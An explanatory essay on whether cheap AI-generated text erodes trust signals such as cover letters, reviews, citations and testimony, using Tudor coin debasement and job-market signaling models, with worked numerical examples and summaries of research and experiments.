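# Does AI-generated text debase shared signals of trust? Credentials, reviews, citations and written testimony

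## What signals and coins have in common

In economics, a signal is something people can observe and use to infer a quality they cannot see. An employer reads a cover letter to judge whether an applicant can do the job, and a shopper looks at a star rating to guess whether a kettle will last. Economists call the person who produces the signal the sender, and the person who reads and acts on it the receiver. Many signals have been believable because faking them took time, skill or nerve. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a fluent letter, review or statement in seconds and at almost no cost, and some observers compare the effect to debasing a currency. Judging that comparison requires knowing how coins lost their value and what makes a signal believable.

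### How coins lose value

People in early modern Europe valued a silver coin for its metal and for the ruler's stamp on it. Weighing silver and testing its purity at every sale was slow and expensive. Munro (2010), in *The Coinages and Monetary Policies of Henry VIII (r. 1509-1547)*, explains that the stamp let people accept coins "by tale", meaning by counting them at face value. For that convenience, they valued a coin slightly above the bullion it contained. The coin was therefore also a signal, because its stamp stood for a quantity of silver that most people never checked.

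Some of that silver was lost while the coins circulated. Coins wore down with handling. Clippers cut slivers from the edges with shears, and a clipped coin did not stand out because mint workers hammered each coin by hand and trimmed it to a rough circle. Sweaters shook coins together in a leather bag and scraped off the metal that stuck to the leather. Counterfeiters passed imitations with less silver in them. Historians' estimates of the combined loss, as Munro reports them, range from 0.2 percent to about 1 percent of the silver a year. At the higher rate, a coinage loses nearly a tenth of its silver in a decade without any decision by the authorities.

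Debasement in the strict sense came from the issuer. A ruler reduced the amount of precious metal in each coin, by adding copper or making the coin lighter, but kept the same face value. The mint could then strike more money from the same silver, and the ruler took a fee on the minting, called seigniorage.

England's Great Debasement is the best-known case. Henry VIII needed money for wars with France and Scotland, and the government of his son, Edward VI, carried the policy further. Li (2025), in *After the debasement (1544-51)*, sets out the stages, of which these are the main ones:

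| Date | Fineness of silver coin | Pure silver in £1 of coin | Face value of coin from one pound weight of pure silver | Seigniorage on that pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1526 | 92.5% | 153.4 g | £2.43 | £0.05 |
| June 1544 | 75% | 116.6 g | £3.20 | £0.58 |
| April 1545 | 50% | 77.8 g | £4.80 | £2.00 |
| April 1547 | 33.3% | 51.8 g | £7.20 | £4.00 |
| April 1551 | 25% | 25.9 g | £14.40 | £8.40 |
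| October 1551 | 92.1% | 114.6 g | £3.26 | £0.05 |

Fineness alone understates the change. It fell by 73 percent, but the coins also became lighter, and the silver in a pound's worth of money fell by 83 percent. The arithmetic is worth a moment, because it explains the temptation. If a mint removes a fraction *x* of the silver from each coin, the same metal yields 1/(1 − *x*) times as much money. With *x* at 0.83 that is nearly six times as much, and the Crown took more than half of the result. Li puts its total gain at about £1,285,000. (Munro dates the whole episode from 1542 to 1553, because the mint first lowered the silver standard in May 1542 and issued base coin again in June 1553.)

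Ordinary people could eventually see some of the debasement. On the worst coins a thin layer of pure silver covered the copper, and according to The Royal Mint's *The Great Debasement and The Tudor Monetary Revolution* it rubbed away first at the highest point of the design, the king's nose, which earned Henry the nickname "Old Coppernose". But coins could also look better without giving people more silver for their money. In January 1549 the mint issued coins of twice the previous fineness and cut their weight to match, so a pound's worth held exactly as much silver as before. The official standard didn't offer much protection either. The Royal Mint Museum describes a trial plate of Henry's reign, a piece of metal against which assayers tested the coinage, that is less than 80 percent silver, so a coin could match it and still fall well short of the old standard.

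Most people could not test a coin properly. The touchstone, the standard tool for judging purity, was accurate only to within two or three percentage points and took training to use. Li notes that a balance with a full set of coin weights cost between 37 and 54 pence in Elizabeth I's reign, when a master mason had recently been earning about 7 pence a day, so the equipment alone cost five to eight days of a skilled man's pay. Merchants who handled large sums weighed their coins, but nearly everyone else just counted them. During Elizabeth's recoinage of 1560, the Earl of Bedford complained that country people could not tell coins of 50 percent silver from coins of 25 percent, and the government sent officers into the counties to stamp a portcullis on the better ones and a greyhound on the worst.

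A bad coin passes *at par* as long as receivers accept it at the same face value as a good one, and whoever spends it gains the difference. Anyone who can tell the two apart has a reason to keep the good coin and spend the bad one, which is the idea behind Gresham's law. Prices do catch up, though in this case slowly and only in part. Munro calculates that English consumer prices rose 123 percent between 1541 and 1556, while the loss of silver alone would have implied a rise of 492 percent. Merchants who spent the new coins before prices rose profited at the public's expense. The poor lost the most, because the prices of food, clothing and shelter generally rose furthest.

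### Why a costly letter is believable

A scale can settle an argument about the silver in a coin, but a cover letter does not contain the applicant's ability, so its reader needs some other reason to think that a good letter comes from an able applicant. The economist Michael Spence supplied one in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) names him, with George Akerlof and Joseph Stiglitz, as a founder of the theory of markets in which one side knows more than the other. Spence starts from an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, and he compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The applicant can choose to acquire visible marks, such as an education, at a cost. His central condition is that a mark distinguishes good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less.

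Suppose being thought able is worth 10 to any applicant, in arbitrary units. On the same scale, writing a good letter takes 4 units of effort for an able applicant, who knows the work and writes about it easily, and 12 for a weak applicant, who needs research, borrowed help and lost evenings. The able applicant gains 10 − 4 = 6 by writing, while the weak applicant would lose 2 and so doesn't write. Only able people send good letters, so an employer who reads one can safely conclude that its writer is able, even if nothing in the letter bears directly on the job.

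Economists call this outcome *separating*, meaning that senders of different quality send different signals. The letter is a *costly signal*, and it works because it costs the two applicants different amounts. A letter that cost everybody 9 would be expensive but useless as a signal. Stafford points out in *When trusted signals collapse* that the same rule applies in biology, where an animal's signal remains reliable only if it costs fakers more than it costs honest signallers.

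The *informational value* of a signal is how much it improves the receiver's estimate of the hidden quality. Suppose half of all applicants are able. Without letters, an employer can only put each applicant's chance of being able at one in two. With separating letters, the employer knows which applicants are able, and the informational value is as high as it can be. If half of the weak applicants find a way to produce a good letter, then out of every hundred applicants, fifty able and twenty-five weak ones send one. A letter then raises the chance that its writer is able from one in two to two in three, so it still has some value, as a coin of 50 percent silver does.

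If the cost of a good letter falls to 1 for able applicants and 3 for weak ones, the letter still costs the weak three times as much, but both costs are far below the prize of 10, so everybody writes one. This is *pooling*: senders of different quality send the same signal, and the receiver learns nothing from it. The employer's odds are back to one in two. Spence's general point is that a difference in cost is necessary but not sufficient for a signal to tell senders apart. The signal must also cost able senders less than it is worth and weak senders more.

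In the pooled case, employers will eventually notice that letter-writers are only average, and so worth 5 in this example instead of 10. Yet no applicant gains by stopping, because an employer who takes a missing letter as proof of weakness will offer nothing, and 5 minus a cost of 1 or 3 is better than nothing. Spence found the same possibility in his own model, where a job requirement can persist indefinitely without conveying any information. That everyone still demands a letter is therefore poor evidence that letters still distinguish strong applicants from weak ones.

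Until employers notice that a letter no longer distinguishes one writer from another, it still earns its writer the full 10. Such a signal is *debased* in the same sense as a coin, because its informational value has fallen but receivers still accept it at face value. How long this lasts depends on what receivers learn afterwards. After hiring, Spence's employer discovers what a new worker can do, revises his beliefs about the signal, and adjusts the next round of offers. Receivers who seldom learn the truth have much less evidence for revising their beliefs.

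They can pay to learn it. *Verification cost* is what a receiver pays to check whether a signal is sound, such as the cost of the Tudor shopkeeper's balance and weights. If a trial task costs our employer 3 per applicant, testing a hundred applicants costs 300. A letter that separates the applicants is appealing because it saves the employer that 300.

Losing a signal does not always leave people worse off. In Spence's example, the signal is schooling, which adds nothing to anyone's output. One group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. A unit of schooling costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5, so any requirement between one and two units separates them. If the groups are of equal size, employers without a signal would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the signal, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive earn 2 but spend more than 0.5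 on schooling, so both groups end up below 1.5. Spence concedes that matching the right people to the right jobs also has a value to society that must be counted. Still, the old signals were trustworthy partly because they required effort that had no other use.

### What makes a signal shared

A signal is shared when many receivers rely on it, nobody owns it, and each sender's misuse harms all the other senders a little. The harm spreads because receivers cannot judge each sender individually. As Spence observes, they treat a person as the average member of the group that looks the same, so each new member moves the average that receivers apply to everyone in the group.

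In the letter example, one weak applicant might find a way to join five hundred able applicants who write letters. If employers know the proportions, the value of a letter drops from 10 to about 9.98. Each able applicant loses about 0.02, too little to notice, while the newcomer gains nearly 10, which equals the able applicants' combined loss. If employers don't know the proportions, the able applicants lose nothing at first, and the employer who hires the newcomer bears the whole loss. Either way, the newcomer has no reason to hold back. Spence assumes that senders are numerous and enter the market only occasionally, as most job seekers do, so they have little reputation for honest signaling to protect.

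The effect of AI-generated text on written signals is more like clipping, in which individuals shaved metal from coins, than like Henry VIII's debasement of the coinage. Henry controlled the coinage he debased, and Elizabeth I could later recall and remint it. Degrees also have issuers, which can lower or defend their own standards. But cover letters and most other written signals have no issuer, so no one has the authority to restore them.

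Four kinds of signal matter most when text is easy to produce. Employers take credentials and applications, including degrees, references, cover letters and freelancers' proposals, as evidence of ability and serious interest in the job. Shoppers take an online review as evidence that a real customer bought the product and formed an honest opinion of it, and a star rating averages many such opinions. A citation in a scholarly or legal text is supposed to show that the source exists, that the author consulted it and that it supports the claim. Universities and funders also count citations to measure a work's influence. Written testimony, from a sworn witness statement to a citizen's letter to a public inquiry, is supposed to show that a particular person saw, suffered or believes something and will answer for saying so. Spence counts psychological costs as well as money and time, and for a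 lying witness the main cost has always been fear of punishment rather than the effort of writing.

One view is that AI-generated text lowers the informational value of these signals, as copper lowered the value of English silver, because senders of every quality now produce the same polished text, receivers keep accepting it because checking takes a lot of work, and honest senders can no longer stand out. Another view is that receivers notice, discount whatever anyone can produce without effort, and rely instead on signals that are still hard to fake. Some people, such as Stafford, accept part of each view. He expects disruption wherever readers have come to treat text as a sign of effort and ability, but he also thinks employers and marketplaces can devise new ways of screening.

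## The case that AI debases shared signals

### Counterfeit people and empty messages

The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI with counterfeit money in "The Problem of Counterfeit People", a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes his argument that counterfeiting has always counted as a very serious crime because it undermines the trust on which society depends. AI now lets anybody make "counterfeit people", programs that pass for human beings online. Dennett thought they would pass easily because people tend to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person with beliefs and intentions. He called this habit the intentional stance and thought even experts would find it almost impossible to resist.

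His worry extends to written signals such as reviews and witness statements, which are useful only if a real person vouches for the text. In the Tufts Now interview *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he ranks the loss of trust above lost jobs and changes in warfare, and predicts that AI will destroy "testimony and evidence". The essay excerpts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* suggest that counterfeit people might talk their audience into beliefs that leave it open to further manipulation, or that the audience might simply stop paying attention, which would mean ignoring genuine text too.

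Schliesser doubts that counterfeit money did society much harm. He argues that it mainly hurt the sovereign, by weakening control over the currency used to collect taxes and pay salaries, and that in many periods it helped trade when gold and silver coins were scarce. Dennett's warning may still fit text better than money, because each holder of a counterfeit coin can spend it as long as sellers accept it, while shoppers who believe a fake review end up with a bad product.

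The economist Joshua Gans reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on fake people. In a newsletter essay on "AI slop", meaning content made with AI and minimal effort, he argues that when communication was expensive, widespread disinformation was seldom profitable, so the cost kept out more bad messages than good ones. When the cost falls, more of the new messages are therefore bad, as happened with spam email. Some people will believe the falsehoods, but Gans thinks the critical problem is that people stop trusting anything to be informative, so honest senders can no longer inform anyone.

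Gans (2024), in *How will Generative AI impact Communication?*, gives a condition that shows how AI-generated text could debase a shared signal. A reader who cannot tell good messages from bad ones in advance will read them only if the chance of a good one, multiplied by its value, is at least as great as the effort of reading. If a good message is worth 10 to her, a bad one is worth nothing, and the effort of reading one counts as 3, she reads everything as long as at least 30 percent of messages are good. If more bad messages reduce that share to 25 percent, she does best to read none of them, so the good ones go unread too.

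Senders can avoid this outcome if their effort shows. In Gans's signalling model, readers act only on messages that visibly took enough work, and AI makes work harder to see because messages that took no work look the same. His worked example implies that if AI halves the chance that a given amount of effort shows, the share of good messages that get through falls to a quarter of what it was, since good senders also put in less work. Gans compares this with a model in which AI mostly helps because it makes messages clearer and easier to absorb. His pessimism therefore applies more to text people read as evidence of effort, such as cover letters, than to text they read for its content, such as instructions.

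### Text that nobody answers for

In *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* (2025), the computer scientist Srivastava describes a "covenant" under which readers could once assume that a human mind lay behind any text. In one of his examples, a judge reads a beautifully written letter of remorse. If a program composed it, the judge learns very little about whether the defendant feels remorse.

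The covenant also gave readers somebody to hold responsible. They could criticise an author, demand a retraction or sue. With AI-generated text, Srivastava argues, responsibility is spread across the person who wrote the prompt, the company that trained the model and the people whose writing went into the training data. He calls text that readers cannot distinguish from human writing an "epistemic doppelgänger", and he proposes to measure the resulting doubt as "authorship entropy":

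H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

Here P(a) is the probability that candidate *a*, such as a human being or a given model, wrote the text. A reader who is 95 percent sure that a person wrote a letter, and otherwise suspects one model, has about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. At even odds the uncertainty is 1 bit, the maximum for two candidates.

Authorship entropy does not quite capture the loss of accountability. If everyone knew that a machine had written every review, authorship entropy would be zero, but shoppers would still have no customers' opinions to rely on. A court, meanwhile, can hold a witness to a statement she signed, whoever drafted it. Srivastava concedes that many of his concepts remain speculative without empirical grounding. His argument is strongest for unsigned or barely attributed text, where readers could connect the words to a person only by presuming that a human wrote them.

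### When a good letter costs almost nothing

In the letter example from the previous section, being thought able is worth 10 units of effort, and a good letter takes able applicants 4 units and weak applicants 12. If AI cuts those figures to 1 and 2, a good letter becomes worth writing for both groups, so both write one. If half of all applicants are able, an employer who reads a good letter still has the same 50 percent estimate that the applicant is able.

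The costs need not fall that far. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models applicants who can buy AI assistance, and his conditions also apply to this example. All weak applicants are willing to write if the letter costs them no more than the prize times the share of applicants who are able, which here is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If it costs them between 5 and 10, only some of them write. At a cost of 8, for example, weak applicants keep joining until only 80 percent of the writers are able, which makes a letter worth 8 to employers.

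| Cost of a good letter to a weak applicant | Share of weak applicants who write one | Chance that a letter-writer is able |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | None | 100% |
| 8 | 25% | 80% |
| 6 | 67% | 60% |
| 5 or less | All | 50% |

In this example, employers can learn nothing from the letter by the time the effort it takes a weak applicant has fallen to 5. A further fall to 2 makes the letter easier to write but doesn't change what employers learn. A fairly modest writing tool could therefore do most of the damage, and later, better tools might do little more.

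An able applicant can try to stand out by writing a better letter. Suppose a letter five times as elaborate takes five times as much effort, which is 5 units for an able applicant and 10 for a weak one. A weak applicant then no longer benefits from copying it. The able applicant is left with 10 − 5 = 5, compared with 4 from an ordinary letter that employers value at 5. The letter becomes informative again, but able applicants now put more effort into it than before AI.

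This escape works only if extra quality still takes the weak applicant more effort. If AI makes each further improvement take both applicants the same effort, the able applicant must add 8 units before copying stops being worthwhile for the weak one. That leaves the able applicant with 10 − 9 = 1, so the ordinary letter is the better choice and everyone stays in the pool. Vaccari explains why the gap in effort might narrow or even reverse. Weak writers save more effort by using AI and so adopt it sooner, and for a while an improvement can take them less effort than it takes an able applicant who still writes by hand.

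In *AI and the Market for Signals*, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) also find that cheap imitation can make able people work harder. In their model, young workers submit output as proof of skill and can buy AI output to pass off as their own. When less able workers buy it, the most able must produce more to stand apart, so they put in more effort than before unless AI is very cheap. As the price of AI output falls towards zero, standing apart stops being worthwhile for anyone. The case for debasement is therefore strongest where AI is very cheap and good enough to match any extra work an able sender might add.

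### When fakes mix with honest reviews

Cover letters lose value because applicants change how they write them. Reviews can lose value even if every honest customer keeps writing as before, because fake reviews dilute the honest ones.

Suppose that half of all products are good, and that an honest reviewer gives five stars to a good product 80 percent of the time and to a bad one 20 percent of the time. A share *f* of all reviews are fakes, all with five stars, and they fall on good and bad products alike. The chance that a given review of a good product has five stars is then 0.8(1 − *f*) + *f*. For a bad product it is 0.2(1 − *f*) + *f*. Because the two kinds of product are equally common, the chance that a five-star review belongs to a good product is the first number divided by the sum of both:

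P(good | five stars) = (0.8 + 0.2*f*) / (1 + *f*)

| Share of reviews that are fake (*f*) | Chance that a five-star product is good | Share of all reviews with five stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.1 | about 75% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 90% |

Shoppers can easily miss this decline. On the page, they see only higher ratings, which they would also see if products were improving. When a tenth of reviews are fake, a product they chose because of a five-star review disappoints them about 25 percent of the time instead of 20. Even a shopper who knew the old rate exactly would need to track more than 400 purchases to have a good chance of detecting that change by the usual statistical standards. And someone whose kettle breaks cannot tell whether the review was fake or came from an honest customer who happened to get a good kettle.

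The formula probably understates the problem in one respect, because makers of bad products have more to gain from fake reviews. If all the fakes went to bad products, only 65 percent of five-star reviews would be for good products at *f* = 0.1. At *f* = 0.5 the figure would be 27 percent. A shopper who read no reviews could assume 50 percent, so a five-star review would be evidence that the product was bad.

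In another respect, the formula overstates the problem because it covers only a single review. If half of all reviews were fake and the fakes were spread evenly across products, a good product would still average 90 percent five-star reviews and a bad one 60 percent, so a shopper who read fifty could usually tell them apart. Reviews with fewer stars would also be as informative as before, since none of the fakes in this example are negative. Reading many reviews and relying on the lower ratings both fail if sellers concentrate fakes on bad products or post negative reviews of their rivals.

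### Why no one stops it

A sender who misuses a shared signal keeps the gain, while everyone who relies on the signal shares the loss. The ecologist Garrett Hardin described this incentive in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture gets the whole benefit of that animal, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) applies the idea to software, where contributors can generate code and bug reports faster than reviewers can check them.

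One of their cases is curl, an open-source project that paid people for reporting security flaws. It ended the payments in January 2026 because plausible but unfounded AI-generated reports were taking up too much of its reviewers' time. By October, the maintainer Daniel Stenberg reported that the invented flaws had largely disappeared. Better models, the end of the payments, or both may explain that. But accurate AI-assisted reports, often hundreds of lines long, kept arriving in large numbers. On the Linux kernel's security list, different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Honest senders can evidently strain a shared resource too, if their reports take little effort to send but a lot of other people's time to read.

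Receivers could protect the signal by checking it, but checking usually costs more than generating. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write misleading articles and AI agents check them. Checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as generation. Since machines did both jobs, the gap will not close just because receivers start using AI too. Checking can still be worth the money when the decision matters enough. An employer hiring someone for ten years can afford a check that costs 169 times as much as a letter that cost almost nothing, but a shopper choosing a kettle may not bother with a check that takes ten minutes.

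Checking also has a commons problem. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that a research paper's author puts an argument together once, while each reader who wants to verify it must reconstruct it. Unless readers share their results, they all repeat the same work. A reader who shares them does all the work but gets only a small part of the benefit. Many will therefore act on unchecked text, and a model by the economist David McAdams suggests that a greater volume of text makes this worse. He finds that people spend less time filtering as new content floods in, which lowers the quality of what they pass on, according to *When More Information Makes Us Less Informed* (Fuqua School of Business).

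*Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (Malhotra, 2026) treats trust itself as a commons, which neither Hardin nor the political scientist Elinor Ostrom did. In Malhotra's simulation, attention to unreliable content reduces trust. Lower trust makes reliable content harder to process, so people turn to it less, and trust falls further. Whether trust recovers or collapses depends mainly on the strength of repair relative to the strength of harm. Malhotra chose both values instead of estimating them from data, so the simulation shows that a downward spiral is possible but not how likely it is.

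Hardin's tragedy is not inevitable either. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) cites Ostrom's finding that communities have sustained commons for long periods, provided they could police the boundary and govern what happened inside it. The curl maintainers had such a boundary and used it when they ended the payments. A shopping site also has one, since it decides who may post a review. Nobody decides who may write a cover letter or a letter to a public inquiry, so the commons argument applies more strongly to those than to ratings on a single site.

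### What would prove the view wrong

If AI debases a signal, the signal should predict the hidden quality less well than it did before AI made text easy to produce. Good letters should be weaker predictors of later job performance, and high ratings weaker predictors of whether buyers return the product. Testing this requires a measure of quality independent of the signal. Galdin and Silbert attempt such a test for job applications in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). The drop should also be largest for signals that took effort mainly in the writing. If letters still predicted performance as well as before where most applicants use AI, the argument that AI debases signals by making them easier to write would be wrong, at least for letters.

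The comparison with coins also requires receivers to react slowly. If employers give letters less weight as soon as the letters become less informative, the signal has still lost value, but employers no longer accept it at face value and fewer people are deceived. Dennett and Gans both fear a later stage, in which people disbelieve honest senders too. Evidence of widespread distrust would support that fear but count against the idea that people still accept bad signals at face value.

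If AI debases a signal, honest senders should start to give up on it. George Akerlof described a similar process in the used-car market, where owners of good cars leave because buyers cannot tell which cars are good. Here, able applicants would stop tailoring their letters and careful customers would stop writing reviews. Cetemen and Ozdenoren's result makes this harder to test, because able people may work harder for a while before they stop. Researchers would therefore need to measure effort as well as participation. If honest senders worked harder and readers could still tell them apart from the rest, the signal would still be informative, but honest senders would be worse off.

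Finally, the loss matters much less if receivers can replace the signal cheaply. Gans acknowledges that good spam filters made email usable again, but he expects AI to defeat filters that judge content and to imitate trusted sources. Vaccari's model gives more reason for optimism. It includes *hard evidence*, meaning evidence that AI can do little to help the sender produce, such as a supervised work trial. If passing the trial would cost a weak applicant the full prize of 10, able applicants can prove themselves however cheap letters become. An employer who can run such a trial for a few pence per applicant loses very little. At 3 per applicant, as in the earlier example, the employer must pay a good deal for information that applicants used to supply at their own expense.

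## The case that readers adjust and sound signals survive

People who expect sound signals to survive argue that readers have a reason to adjust, because they lose money or time when they misread a signal. An employer who keeps trusting letters that anyone can produce, for example, pays an able worker's wage for average work. Proponents accept that AI has made text easy to produce, but they expect readers to discount it and look for better evidence. They also argue that writing was seldom the hard part of deceiving people, and that polished prose was never a fair test of ability.

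### What discounting saves

In the letter example, an employer who notices that everybody now writes a good letter offers 5 instead of 10. She knows less about each applicant than before, but on average she gets what she pays for. The lost information costs her at most what it would cost to get it another way, perhaps through an interview, a supervised trial or a look at the applicant's work history.

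The trial task in that example costs 300 for a hundred applicants, but the old letters took 200 units of effort, 4 from each of fifty able applicants. If applicants stop writing letters and the trial takes them little time, the net loss is 100. If the trial cost less than 2 per applicant, employers and applicants together would be better off than they were with the letters. Some employers may still prefer not to use a trial, since they would bear the cost.

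### When AI makes a signal more informative

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, calculate how much a reader can still learn after she has adjusted. In their model, a sender writes a pitch, such as a cover letter or a business proposal, of quality *s*:

s = a + e_n + G·e_g + ε

Here *a* is the sender's effort, *e_n* is expertise, and *e_g* is the AI boost, or how much AI improves that sender's pitch. *G* is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't, and *ε* is random noise. The reader knows whether AI is available but not how much it helped a given sender.

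The reader starts from the average expertise of all senders, then raises or lowers her estimate according to how much better or worse the pitch is than she expected. Her expectation already includes the average boost from AI, so if AI improved every pitch by the same amount, she would subtract that amount and lose no information.

That subtraction wasn't possible with the letters in the earlier example, because a letter was either good or not, and AI brought everyone up to the same standard. Cowgill makes a related point in *Does AI Cheapen Talk? (Bo Cowgill Pt. 1)*, an interview with Benzell and Fradkin. He suspects that AI often hides talent because too many people already score near the top of existing tests. A test with more room at the top might let the most able people use AI to pull ahead.

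In practice AI helps some people more than others, and the reader cannot subtract a boost she doesn't know. Cowgill and colleagues measure her error as the squared gap between her estimate and the sender's true expertise. Averaged over all senders, it comes to

average error = (1 − ρ²) × V_n

where *V_n* is the variance of expertise, a measure of how widely it differs between senders, and *ρ* is the correlation between the pitch and expertise. If ρ² is 0, the pitch is useless, and if it is 1, the pitch reveals expertise exactly. With AI available,

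ρ² = (V_n + C)² / [V_n × (V_n + 2C + V_g + V_ε)]

*V_g* and *V_ε* are the variances of the boost and the noise. *C* is the covariance of boost and expertise, which is positive if AI helps experts more and negative if it helps non-experts more. Without AI, *C* and *V_g* are zero and ρ² is *V_n* / (*V_n* + *V_ε*).

Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the boost has a variance of 0.25:

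| Situation | Covariance (C) | Variance of pitch quality | ρ² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI helps non-experts more | −0.3 | 1.65 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Boost unrelated to expertise | 0 | 2.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| AI helps experts more | +0.3 | 2.85 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

When the boost is unrelated to expertise, the error still rises by 11 percent, because a strong pitch may now come from someone who happens to be good at using a chatbot. The pitches also vary more than they did without AI, so variety alone doesn't show that a signal has survived. With these variances, AI improves screening only if the covariance is above about 0.11, out of a possible maximum of 0.5. (In principle a very negative covariance could help too, since weak pitches would then identify the experts, but the boost in this example varies too little for that.)

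Readers in this model adjust perfectly, yet in two of the three cases with AI they know less than before. Discounting keeps them from overpaying on average, but it cannot recover information that the pitch no longer contains.

The favourable case seems possible. Cowgill and colleagues describe an informal demonstration from 2022. The science communicator Cleo Abram and a trained artist each made pictures with and without an image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results. The tool improved both sets of pictures, but the artist gained more because they had the vocabulary to ask for specific techniques and styles from art history.

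### What readers did with ChatGPT pitches

Cowgill and colleagues ran experiments in the spring and summer of 2023. They recruited 343 senders to write pitches and 801 evaluators to judge them through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid studies. About half took part in a hiring exercise and the other half in a start-up investment exercise. Each job applicant had worked in either data science or management consulting, and each entrepreneur had experience in either retail or education. Every sender wrote one pitch for each of the two fields in their exercise, so half of all pitches came from people without the relevant experience. The senders first wrote unaided and then revised each pitch with ChatGPT.

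Evaluators with experience hiring or investing in the field each read eight pitches, and the researchers told them which ones ChatGPT had helped with. For each pitch, the evaluators estimated the probability that the writer had really worked in the field and gave a rating from 1 to 5. They also said how much they would pay, up to $100, for a background check on the applicant or market research on the business idea.

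| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of pitch | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| Experts' lead over non-experts in ratings | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Average estimated chance that the writer was an expert | 45% | 45% |
| Judgments that were confident and right | 22% | 19% |
| Judgments that were confident and wrong | 17% | 16% |
| Amount offered for further evidence | $37.27 | $39.37 |

Evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches higher but did not think their writers were more likely to be experts, so they apparently attributed the extra polish to the software. They also found it harder to tell experts from non-experts. Their uncertainty rose by 4 percent, and their squared error rose by 9 percent on a logarithmic scale. On the ordinary scale, the squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be due to chance.

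The paper's counts of individual judgments help explain why the two scales differ. A judgment counts as confident here if it put the probability in the top or bottom fifth of the range. ChatGPT reduced the share of judgments that were confident and right, and slightly reduced the share that were confident and wrong. Evaluators mostly became more hesitant, as readers should when the evidence is weaker.

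The pitches were a weak signal even without ChatGPT. Answering "50 percent" every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' error with or without ChatGPT. Experts did receive higher ratings on average, so the pitches contained some information, but evaluators read too much into them. The weakness of the signal means AI had less information to remove. The evaluators' misjudgment also casts doubt on the idea that experienced readers give a signal the weight it deserves.

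The evaluators' demand for costlier evidence rose by about 6 to 9 percent, or a little over $2 per pitch, although the question was hypothetical. In a follow-up survey, people with hiring experience most often preferred interviews as evidence, and people with investing experience preferred market research.

The averages combine opposite effects in two groups of senders. Over all senders, the estimated covariance was −0.012. Because half of the pitches came from experts, this means ChatGPT raised experts' ratings by about 0.05 points less than non-experts', a difference of borderline statistical significance. Experts gained about 0.14 points less than non-experts among senders from English-speaking countries, but about 0.22 points more among senders from other countries. As a result, squared errors in screening, on the logarithmic measure, rose by nearly a fifth for the first group and fell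 by about a sixth for the second.

Cowgill and colleagues suggest that a non-expert who is fluent in English can keep questioning ChatGPT until the pitch sounds convincing. Someone with weaker English may need to know the field, and therefore its English terms, to get as much out of the tool. The evaluators' uncertainty also changed in the expected direction, but not by enough to rule out chance.

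These experiments probably understate the loss in ordinary hiring. Employers seldom know for certain which letters a chatbot helped to write. The senders all wrote a full draft before they opened ChatGPT, while a hurried applicant may give it little more than the job advertisement. The ChatGPT of 2023 was also much weaker than current models, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the present. The theoretical model's main conclusion, that the effect depends on whom AI helps most, applies to any version of ChatGPT.

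### Reaching an audience and earning its trust

Much of the alarm about AI-generated text concerns disinformation, as do the best-known replies to it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (2023) that AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce but gives bad actors no new capabilities. They think the hard part has always been getting disinformation in front of people, and that AI hasn't changed this. They would therefore strengthen existing defences such as fact-checking instead of trying to detect or label AI-generated content.

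Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, add that most people see very little misinformation even though it is free and plentiful. A small, very active minority consumes most of it, and its members differ from other people in their strong partisanship or distrust of institutions, not in their access. More supply would make a difference only if people wanted misinformation they couldn't already find, and it wouldn't give them more time to read.

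Simon, Altay and Mercier give a similar answer to the worry that AI will make falsehoods more persuasive. If misleading items receive 2 views in every 100, doubling their appeal raises their share only to about 4 percent. They estimate that misinformation's appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for it to draw as many views, and journalists can use AI too. Most people get their news from a handful of familiar outlets, so even a well-written article from an unknown website starts at a disadvantage. They attribute the accuracy of those familiar outlets to professional norms and institutions that have already adapted to photography and film.

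They extend the argument to the *liar's dividend*, the advantage a guilty person gains when real evidence can be dismissed as fake. They point out that convincing fakes have been possible for decades, and that whether a denial works probably depends more on the audience's partisanship and existing trust in the person than on the technology.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's post objected that AI has a new ability to tailor messages to one person and keep the conversation going. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots would befriend people at scale and then mislead them. That argument relied on the limits of the tools of the time, and it now looks weaker than their argument about attention. Their scepticism about AI's effect on elections looks stronger. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that the large effects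 people had predicted did not occur in 2024 and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

Elections are a favourable case for this argument, because many voters have firm loyalties and many sources to compare. A shopper choosing a kettle has no such loyalty. The shop also distributes the reviews, displaying each accepted one on the product page and counting it in the average. Employers likewise invite applications and expect to read them. Writing was a larger part of the work of faking signals like these than it was in elections, so automating it removes more of the protection.

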